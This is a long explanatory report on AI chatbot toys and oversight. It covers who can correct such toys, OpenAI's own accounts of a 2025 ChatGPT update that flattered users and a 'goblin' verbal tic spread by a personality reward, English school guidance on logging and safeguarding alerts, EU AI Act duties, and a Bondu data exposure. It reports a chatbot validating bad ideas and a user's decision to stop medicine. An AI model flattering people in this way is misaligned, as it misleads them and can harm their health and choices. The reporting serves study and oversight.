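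| Model provider | The text that passes through its model | Set rules, monitor use, cut off access | OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report |
| Retailer | The listing, reviews and complaints | Demand tests, remove the toy, offer refunds | Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings in November 2026 |
| Outside tester | What the toy says and does during the test | Publish the results, warn families, test again | PIRG tested Kumma in November 2025, December 2025 and 2026 |

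The toy maker has the most control because it can usually change the instructions on its servers, which alters every toy at once, including those already in homes. Stopping sales does not change the toys that families already own. When FoloToy took Kumma off sale, those families most needed to know whether their bears would keep working, and on which AI model.

A provider can affect toys in homes too by cutting off access to its model. But this works only if the maker has no other model ready, and it can leave a child with a toy that suddenly stops talking.

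Providers could act much earlier, when a toy company signs up. PIRG's March 2026 report on providers' rules, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, found that the rules on who may use a chatbot differ from those on who may build with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all bar children under 13 from using their chatbots directly, according to The Defender. But OpenAI lets other companies build children's products on its models, as long as they don't exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. PIRG found about 20 toys for sale that used OpenAI's technology.

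Google's stricter rule forbids developers from using its Gemini models in products for under-18s. PIRG still found toys running on Google's AI, including Miko robots and a plush called BubblePal, as Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* also notes. An unenforced ban may be worse than conditional permission, because a toy maker breaking the rules has a reason not to ask the provider for help.

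Retailers had no power over Kumma in 2025 because FoloToy sold it through its own website, but they matter more for the toys that PIRG tested the following year. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed that they were safe. The groups and experts had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site, according to Daily Voice. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving an age range of 16 to 18, a mismatch that retailers can spot without testing the toy.

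Amazon told Denver7, for *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, that it had removed some products while it investigated. In early December it announced that AI toys would need its approval before going on sale and would have to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Whether this would stop a toy like the panda depends on how long Amazon's checkers talk to it, as both the panda and the bunny might well pass a 15-minute test. New York has joined California in passing a law that will stop sales of such toys for several years.

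PIRG had no authority over any of these companies, but publishing its results led them to act. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after publication, and in 2026 three large retailers removed listings after PIRG shared its findings with them. However, an outside tester can't see a toy's prompt, filter or model version, so it can report that the toy has improved but not explain why.

### Why outsiders found the fault first

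OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors the use of its models for violations and gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy makers had to use those tools. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report, which suggests that its monitoring either missed the conversations or flagged them and no one acted.

It could miss them partly because the words alone don't show who is speaking. An explicit conversation with an adult may look the same to a model provider as one with a child holding a teddy bear. The provider can tell them apart only if it knows that the text comes from a toy, and it then has to apply stricter limits to everything that toy sends. PIRG signed up with five providers and only one asked what it planned to build, which suggests that providers often don't know this.

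There is no public sign that FoloToy, Alilo or GoLabs caught these faults through its own monitoring before PIRG did. Companies rarely announce problems they have found and fixed themselves, so successful monitoring could be more common than it appears. But Alilo missed the fault even after a public warning about what to look for. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond when asked about Common Sense Media's critical findings on their toys. Curio pointed to parental permission and control, and to its work with an outside organisation on children's online safety.

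PIRG's method was inexpensive, and an employee with a list of questions could have held the same conversations with Kumma in an afternoon before it went on sale. A toy company may not think to do this if it mainly tests whether the toy works, using the friendly questions it expects from customers. It also has a financial reason to stop looking for faults once the toy seems ready, whereas a consumer group has reason to continue until it finds one. PIRG's tests are therefore good for finding faults but a poor guide to how a toy usually behaves.

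FoloToy claimed that its website let parents monitor their child's experience, but PIRG found that it offered no information about how a child used Kumma. Curio did better, providing full and reasonably accurate transcripts in real time. None of the toys in the 2025 tests could alert parents when a worrying topic came up, so parents would have had to read the transcripts to find out.

Miko's app gave parents a weekly summary of how long their child had used the robot. In a week when the testers used it for more than an hour, the app reported 19 minutes. For a toy whose guardrails weaken as a conversation goes on, an error like that would hide the conversations that most need checking. A maker that measured length correctly could review its longest conversations first, since PIRG's testers found the worst replies there.

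## How OpenAI traced two unwanted habits in its chatbots

FoloToy could rewrite Kumma's instructions or connect the bear to another model, but it couldn't see how OpenAI had trained the model it rented. Only the model provider has the training data, the reward signals and enough conversations to trace a habit to its source. OpenAI, which suspended FoloToy in November 2025, has published investigations of two unwanted habits in ChatGPT. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Later models mentioned goblins increasingly often, and OpenAI explained why in April 2026.

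OpenAI wrote both accounts itself, released few of the underlying figures and discussed only its own products, not toys. The accounts are still valuable because each traces a behaviour to a reward signal that encouraged it.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI regularly trains ChatGPT's model further between major releases, first on examples of good replies and then with a combination of reward signals. The update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 included changes to memory, newer data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

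The updated model praised users' ideas, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user said ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

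OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May adds that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen even if each change is safe alone. Suppose a student shares a weak essay. An honest reply earns 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply earns 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w*, then

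total score = (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × approval

| Weight of approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If the weight starts at 0.1 and each of two changes adds 0.2, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, so engineers who tested the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

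OpenAI also tested the combined update before release:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
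| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Flattery and unjustified agreement | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

### When users approve and experts do not

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just added that kind of feedback to training, so it had trained the model partly to win the same approval it then used as evidence that the training had worked.

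People also tend to like flattering advice even when it does them no good. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in *Science* that tested 11 models and ran experiments with 2,405 participants. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who received validating advice about a conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured the same misleading preference more precisely.

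Approval is an even weaker guide for a tutor, because students who don't know their answer is wrong have no reason to give a thumbs-down when the tutor praises it.

Accounts differ on how clearly the experts had identified the fault. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team's warning never became part of the formal test results. A dated record of testers' comments would show how clearly they had identified the fault.

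OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision. In a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison said he thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers (Willison, 2025).

A tester's unease is not necessarily a reason to stop a release. Testers may have felt uneasy about other updates that turned out well, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened. But OpenAI could have delayed the release to give the old and new versions the same bad business plans and flawed essays and count how often each version praised them. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

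### The rollback and the new release rules

Complaints began immediately, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change reached users faster than a different model could, but it did not change the training that had caused the flattery.

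The rollback removed the newest cause of flattery but left older ones in place. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. The thumbs-up reward therefore can't explain all of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the restored version's gains in maths, science and coding.

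OpenAI then changed its release rules. Its safety review would formally consider whether problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality should block a launch. Testers' judgements could stop a release even if the A/B results were good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try an early version, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

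These rules give experts more influence, but they don't remove the commercial reasons for pleasing users. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds (Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*). Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A year later, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT flattering to keep people, including minors, using it as long as possible (Tom’s Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*).

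Reducing flattery can have drawbacks too. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from earlier that month on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the August model. OpenAI released the update even though its score also fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100 on a set of difficult health questions and from 51.73 to 48.68 on a mental health test.

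The 2025 rules required OpenAI to consider such problems, but not to block every update that had them, so this release didn't necessarily break the rules. Outsiders can see how much the change reduced accuracy, but OpenAI published no before-and-after results for flattery.

### Counting goblins

A habit of mentioning goblins is much easier to measure than flattery. Investigators can't measure flattery by counting words, because "great idea" is flattery only if the idea is bad.

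In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, which Wu and colleagues define as recurring expressions that have little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

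A 175% rise made the word 2.75 times as common as before, but it could still have been rare. If "goblin" had appeared once in 100,000 replies before the rise, it would have appeared about once in 36,000 afterwards. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, and at the time it didn't see much cause for alarm.

The habit grew, and after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples, including a reply that called ovens "filthy little goblins". OpenAI investigated again, looking at where the mentions came from.

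ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was called Nerdy. Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who used humour to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

Suppose ChatGPT wrote a million replies containing 3,000 mentions in total:

| | Replies | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 1,000 replies |
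|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 2,001 | 80.0 |
| Everything else | 975,000 | 999 | 1.02 |

Nerdy mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of everything else. The invented totals don't affect this ratio, which depends only on OpenAI's two percentages:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Dividing 66.7 by 2.5 gives only 26.7, which compares Nerdy with the average for all replies, including Nerdy's own. The figures count mentions, so a reply that mentions goblins three times counts three times.

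This concentration showed that goblin mentions hadn't increased evenly across ChatGPT, but it had several possible explanations. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and people who chose that personality might also ask more questions about fantasy games. And a third of the mentions came from replies that didn't use the prompt.

### From the personality to its reward

OpenAI had trained the model to follow the Nerdy prompt using a separate reward signal for that style. To check whether this reward had encouraged the habit, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies the model had written during training. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. Because the task was the same, a difference in scores couldn't simply reflect a difference in subject.

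The Nerdy reward scored replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. A reward unaffected by those words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If there were 21 independent datasets, 16 or more would be in favour by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The 76.2% figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

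The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the style around it. A reply that calls a bug a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with a plain word and scored the same reply again, but it doesn't mention such a test in its account. If the reward was for playfulness, removing goblins from the training data might only have replaced one playful tic with another. The investigators did find several more, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

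### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was limited to that prompt, it tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This is compatible with the 78-fold gap, since two rates can both triple while one remains 78 times the other.

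The habit could spread because all the personalities use the same model. Training changes the learned values that the model uses for every reply, whereas a system prompt changes only the text it receives. Nothing in the training limited the change to Nerdy conversations.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often during training. Engineers then reuse some of the model's replies as examples for further training. The reward applies to only one personality, but the examples aren't limited to it, so they can teach the model to mention goblins in ordinary replies. The model then mentions goblins even more often, and some of those replies may become examples too.

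OpenAI searched the example replies used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". This makes the loop plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the increase the loop caused. Measuring that would require training two copies of a model, one with those examples and one without, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

Outside researchers have reproduced part of the process on a small scale. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and measured how often they said it under others. After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", one model used the word in 56.0% of replies with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. Habits generally spread further when the training prompt produced behaviour close to the model's default.

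When a model was trained under Playful Mentor, a persona that sounds a lot like Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed within that persona, with a gap of 61.9 points. This result alone doesn't explain why Nerdy's goblins spread. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to say "goblin" with no system prompt before training it again under a persona, which cut the average gap from 63.5 points to 4.8. Once a habit is part of a model's default behaviour, further training under one persona seems to strengthen it everywhere. The reuse of Nerdy's replies as general examples could have had the same effect. These were small models that learned the word from examples instead of a reward, so the match with ChatGPT is only approximate.

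The researchers also limited the spread by penalising the model during training whenever its replies without a system prompt drifted from those of the original model. In the model described above, use of "goblin" under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while use under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. A provider could use this method to train a playful character for a toy without making its homework tutor playful too.

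### Treating the symptom and removing the cause

OpenAI responded to the goblins in four ways, and each fixed a different part of the problem:

| Response | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | Users could no longer choose the prompt behind two-thirds of the mentions | The habit that existing models had learned |
| Removed the reward that favoured creature words | Later training would no longer encourage them in this way | Existing models and old training examples |
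| Filtered training data containing creature words | Later models would see fewer examples | Existing models |
| Added an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5 would mention creatures less in that tool | The habit itself, and GPT-5.5 in other products |

Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 but didn't end the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with that personality. Training for GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the changes to the reward and the data came too late.

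OpenAI staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI published its explanation only after users found the rule in Codex's public code and Wired reported it. As a joke, OpenAI also gave users who wanted the goblins back a command for removing the rule.

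The instruction was a sensible temporary fix, but a ban on words has side effects. A programmer building a birdwatching app must rely on the model to recognise that pigeons are relevant. A talking toy with the same rule might avoid a child's question about raccoons. Filtering the training data carries a similar risk, because OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both the share of replies that contain a word and the share in which a person judges the word unnecessary. A good fix would reduce the second share while preserving legitimate uses, such as mentions of frogs in biology lessons.

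Some ChatGPT users still saw goblins in its replies after OpenAI announced its fixes. In early May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) listed examples such as "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." OpenAI's account mentions the added instruction only for Codex, which may explain why ChatGPT kept producing them. The TidBITS writer changed his own custom instructions to ask for a direct, factual style, which, like the Codex instruction, treats the symptom.

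### When a harmless habit became worth fixing

OpenAI's first judgement in November was reasonable, since one "little goblin" in a reply harms nobody and some users enjoyed it. But the count showed that the habit was growing, and a charming habit can become tiresome when it appears more often. If three releases in a row had each multiplied the rate by 2.75, the word would have become about 21 times as common.

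The source of the habit gave OpenAI a stronger reason to act. A reward for one optional personality had changed how the model spoke to people who had never chosen that personality. If the reward had favoured false confidence or flattery, the same process could have spread those more serious habits instead.

Verbal habits can also spread from chatbots to people. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 496 participants, who began using a chatbot's preferred words after a brief conversation with it and continued to do so after a distracting task. Toys that teach vocabulary are meant to pass on their words, but the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last in a child who talks to the same toy every day.

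OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because one researcher had noticed them and asked. A more systematic check would send the same few thousand questions to the old and new versions of a model, count every word in the replies, and list the words whose use had risen most. Because the questions stay the same, a rise in "goblin" couldn't come from users asking about a new film. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reports that a writer and colleagues noticed unprompted swearing in ChatGPT in August 2026. Such a check might also catch habits like that.

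A toy maker would struggle to find such habits by counting words in its customers' conversations. Suppose its toys give 20,000 replies a week and "goblin" normally appears once in every 10,000. The maker would expect two mentions a week, and a 175% rise would bring the average to five or six. But chance alone would produce five or more in about one week in 19, so if the maker tracked 1,000 equally rare words, about 50 would reach that level in a typical week even if nothing were wrong. A provider with 100 million replies would see the expected count rise from 10,000 to 27,500, an increase too large to be chance. Toy makers therefore need providers to tell them about such habits, or they need to run their own fixed set of questions whenever the model changes.

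## Rules for logging and alerts, and the risk of keeping children's conversations

OpenAI decided for itself what to count, what to publish and when, but a company that sells a chat tutor to English schools has official guidance on what to record and whom to alert. That guidance, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), sets product safety standards for generative AI offered to schools and colleges in England. It doesn't mention robots, but it would cover a classroom robot that ran on a language model.

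The department issued the first version of the guidance in January 2025 and called its contents "expectations". It then interviewed experts and held discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides on how the guidance developed. The update of 19 January 2026 renamed the expectations "standards" and made them more specific.

### What a tutor should record, and whom it should alert

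A product that pupils use directly should log their prompts and its responses, and analyse its performance metrics. It should alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content, reaches it, or writes something that suggests a child may be at risk. The most serious alerts go to the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The supplier should ask for this person's contact details during setup, confirm them before switching the product on, and send high-risk alerts within an agreed time.

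When the product blocks something, pupils should get an immediate explanation in language suited to their age, and directions to sources of support. Staff should get reports on attempts to reach prohibited content that non-experts can understand without much extra work.

A log like this would show a school that a tutor had given a harmful answer. It might not help the supplier find out why, because the department doesn't list the model's version, the system prompt or the filter's result among the things to record. The department also doesn't say how long to keep the log.

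The department says suppliers should "sufficiently" test new versions and models before release, but doesn't specify how many questions to ask or how long test conversations should be. It expects filtering to work throughout a conversation, which short tests can't show. The company that deals with the school is responsible for meeting the standards, even when its model provider is at fault.

Each supplier also needs a formal complaints procedure that covers how to escalate safety problems and resolve them quickly. The department sets no deadline and names no independent body to hear complaints about a harmful reply. Parents can take complaints about personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

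The standards are guidance, not law. Some sentences use "must", but the document contains no penalties or certification scheme. It refers to laws that bind suppliers or schools, including data protection and equality law, and the Online Safety Act for AI services that search live websites or let users share content. A supplier doesn't break the law merely by keeping no log of pupils' prompts, but a school can refuse to buy the product or make the standards binding on that supplier by writing them into its contract.

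### One message on its way to the safeguarding lead

Suppose a 12-year-old is practising fractions with a chat tutor at an after-school club. At 4.25 on a Friday she types, "can we do more, i dont want to go home, he hits me when mums at work".

| Step | What should happen | How a false alarm could arise | How staff could miss the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The software stores the message and the time | A spoken tutor transcribes "he hits it", about a ball, as "he hits me" | A spoken tutor transcribes "he hits me" as "he is me" |
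| Detection | The software recognises a possible disclosure | Another pupil types the same words as part of a story | The pupil misspells "hits", or spreads her account over several messages |
| Reply | The tutor directs her to a teacher or another person who can help | The tutor interrupts the story with advice about abuse | The tutor sets another fraction |
| Alert | The supplier contacts the safeguarding lead within the agreed time | The supplier sends ten alerts for one story | The alert goes to someone who left in July |
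| Review | The lead reads the message in context and decides what to do | The lead sees one sentence of the story and calls the family | The lead takes it for another false alarm |

The supplier has to confirm the lead's details only once, before the product goes live, but must make them easy for the school to update. A test alert at the start of each term would reveal an outdated address. If the contract requires an alert by the next working day, the lead may not learn of a Friday incident until Monday.

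Under another standard, the department expects products to have default time limits, including a hard limit that ends the session and blocks further use until a teacher or administrator resets it. If the pupil typed her message in the last minute, the session could close before the tutor replied. A developer can avoid this by letting the supportive reply and the alert go through after time runs out.

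Developers of detection software also have to balance missed disclosures against false alarms. Suppose pupils at a large school send the tutor 200,000 messages over ten weeks, and 40 of them are real disclosures. A sensitive setting catches 90% of the disclosures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other messages. A stricter setting catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

| Setting | Disclosures caught | Disclosures missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
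|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 36 | 4 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Strict | 24 | 16 | 100 | 19% |

With the sensitive setting, the lead would get about 21 alerts every school day, nearly all of them false. The teacher of the NAO robot began dismissing good proposals under less serious pressure than this. The strict setting cuts the alerts to two or three a day but misses 16 disclosures. A supplier could keep the sensitive setting and rank the results, sending explicit messages to the lead at once and doubtful ones in a daily list. The department allows for graded responses to signs of distress, from links to support pages up to an alert, but it gives no acceptable rate for false alerts or missed disclosures.

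It also doesn't expect the product to record what the lead decided about each alert, although it does expect teachers' reasons for overriding a time limit to be recorded. Without the lead's decisions, a supplier can't count its false alarms. Missed disclosures are even harder to count because they produce no alert. To find them, someone would have to read a sample of the conversations that the software passed as harmless, most of which would be private and raise no concern.

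### Measuring effort, emotion and time

The 2026 update added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Several of them require new kinds of record.

A product should measure cognitive offloading, which means pupils handing their thinking to the system. It should detect when a pupil clicks to reveal a full solution, pastes in an answer, accepts an automatic completion of more than a few words, or asks the system to do the whole task. Teachers should then see how often pupils ask for this kind of help and how much of it the product gives.

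The second figure could reveal an unexpected behaviour. If pupils ask for full answers as often as before but receive twice as many after a model update, the new version has probably started giving answers away. The figures are less reliable for judging one pupil, because they would count a pupil who pastes in her own answer, drafted elsewhere, as offloading but would miss one who copies another chatbot's answer by hand.

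Products should also report how much each pupil engages with them emotionally and what kind of information the pupil shares, without directly disclosing the pupil's words. A teacher might see only "two messages about family, one unusually long session". This partly protects confidences, but the teacher can't check whether the software understood the messages. The safeguarding lead should receive alerts about repeated disclosures and signs of emotional dependence. The department doesn't specify how much of the conversation an alert should contain, but the lead could hardly assess the message from the after-school club without reading it.

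The third new record is the time each pupil spends on the product. It helps teachers spot heavy use and helps developers find the longest conversations, but only if the timer works better than Miko's.

In the update, the department also expects products not to imply that they have emotions or a personality. They should avoid names, avatars and sentences such as "I think", except in short, clearly marked role play with a teaching purpose. Social robots, such as a humanoid that introduces itself by name and praises a child, would have difficulty meeting this standard. A supplier could argue that the whole lesson is role play, but that would stretch an exception meant for tasks like practising a foreign language. The department and Oxford are still collecting examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, and a robot would be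 a useful example.

### Two suppliers' accounts of how they comply

Suppliers assess themselves against the filtering and monitoring standards. Teachmate (2026), whose software helps teachers prepare material, states that the standards don't apply to it because pupils don't use the product. It says it filters outputs anyway and keeps a log of them for 28 days.

Oak National Academy, which offers teachers an AI lesson assistant called Aila, gave a different answer under the earlier version of the guidance. It said it monitors and collects data on all activity in Aila, and that the software warns and stops anyone who creates potentially harmful material. It also said it could not alert supervisors or school leaders.

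Teachmate is right about the scope of the monitoring standard, and Oak's missing alerts matter less because adults use the product. But pupils still receive what teachers make with these tools. If an error in a September worksheet comes to light in a November test, the original output will no longer be in Teachmate's 28-day log. Oak's statement describes collecting more data, which might preserve the evidence but leaves more to protect.

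Tools that talk directly to pupils need stronger evidence of safety. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* turns the 13 standards into questions that schools can ask any supplier, and answers them for the company's own spoken maths tutor, Skye. A school could also ask to type the invented message into a test account and see who gets the alert and how soon.

### What the EU will require, and when

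The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the classification rules. In education, these cover AI intended to decide admissions, judge what level of education someone should receive, detect cheating in tests, or evaluate what students have learned, including when the results are used to guide what they learn next.

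That last category could include many tutors. A chatbot that marks a pupil's answers and uses the marks to choose the next lesson probably counts, while one that explains fractions on request probably doesn't. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, gives practical examples that are not meant to cover every case. If a company decides that its system is on the list but poses no significant risk, it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

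A high-risk system must record events automatically. Its provider (here, the company that sells the system) and the school using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise. The provider must also monitor how the system performs after sale and report any serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about it and sooner after a death. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a tutor told a pupil where to find pills and the pupil ignored it, the provider would probably not have to report the near miss.

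| | English standards | EU rules for high-risk educational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance | Law |
| Main contents of the log | Pupils' prompts, the product's responses, performance | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system |
| Time to keep logs | No set period, but only the minimum data needed | At least six months |
| Who must hear about a problem | The school's safeguarding lead | A national authority, after a serious incident |
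| In effect | Since January 2026 in their current form | Mostly from 2 December 2027 |

The English standards and EU law cover different problems. A pupil's disclosure of violence at home should trigger an alert under the English standards, but it is not an incident under EU law if the tutor handled it properly. If a tutor gives dangerous advice, the school should receive an alert under the English standards, but they provide no way to warn other schools that use the same tutor.

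The EU's main duties for educational systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which delays the rules on classification and logging but not the chapter on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. That chapter has applied since August, but only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. A tutoring company therefore probably has nothing to report under the chapter yet.

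The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). A British or Chinese company with pupils in Ireland would therefore have to comply.

### Toys in the bedroom

The English standards apply in schools and colleges, and a toy at home has no safeguarding lead, but British product law requires toys to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported in November that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Some makers may have tested their toys without publishing the results, but parents can't tell. The UK government issued a call for evidence on toy safety in 2026 to inform possible new rules, but the call doesn't change what manufacturers have to do now.

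In the EU, an AI toy counts as high-risk only if both the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and toy law requires an independent body to assess the toy before sale. Manufacturers can assess many toys themselves, so plenty of talking toys may fall outside this category. The main duties for high-risk toys start on 2 August 2028. From August 2030, a separate EU toy safety regulation will require manufacturers to consider children's mental health as well as physical dangers.

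Some companies already provide alerts. Bondu's *Trust Center* describes software that checks conversations for signs of risk and notifies parents, who can then read them. This works well when a child asks a toy about matches. But if the child from the after-school club told her toy what she told the tutor, the alert could go to the man who hits her.

A toy maker could send the most serious alerts to a trained reviewer first, but then a stranger would read some families' conversations and have to decide when to call the police or social services. In February, US senator Margaret Hassan (2026) asked the toy maker Bondu whether it looked for signs of abuse in its chat logs and how many reports it had made to law enforcement. She wrote to the company because it had just emerged that almost anyone could access the logs.

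### How two researchers got into Bondu's records

Bondu sells a talking plush toy for children aged three to nine. In January 2026, a neighbour who had ordered two of the toys asked Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, to check whether they were safe. Thacker (2026) explains in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* how he and another researcher, Joel Margolis, gained access to the company's private records.

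Margolis began with Bondu's web systems and, about half an hour in, looked at a list the site sends to every visitor's browser of addresses it may load content from. One address led to a "console" with a Google sign-in button. He expected a portal for parents, but his ordinary Google account opened Bondu's administration panel. Thacker's account worked too. Google had confirmed who they were, but Bondu's software apparently never checked whether they worked for the company.

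According to WIRED, the panel contained transcripts of every conversation children had with the toy, except those that parents or staff had deleted. Hassan's letter, citing WIRED, gives the number as more than 50,000. The panel also showed children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, their relatives' names, the goals parents had set, and each toy's approximate location. The researchers could have restarted toys or changed their built-in software, but they found no way to listen through a microphone or alter a live conversation. A second flaw let anyone who guessed a child's ID number retrieve that child's profile.

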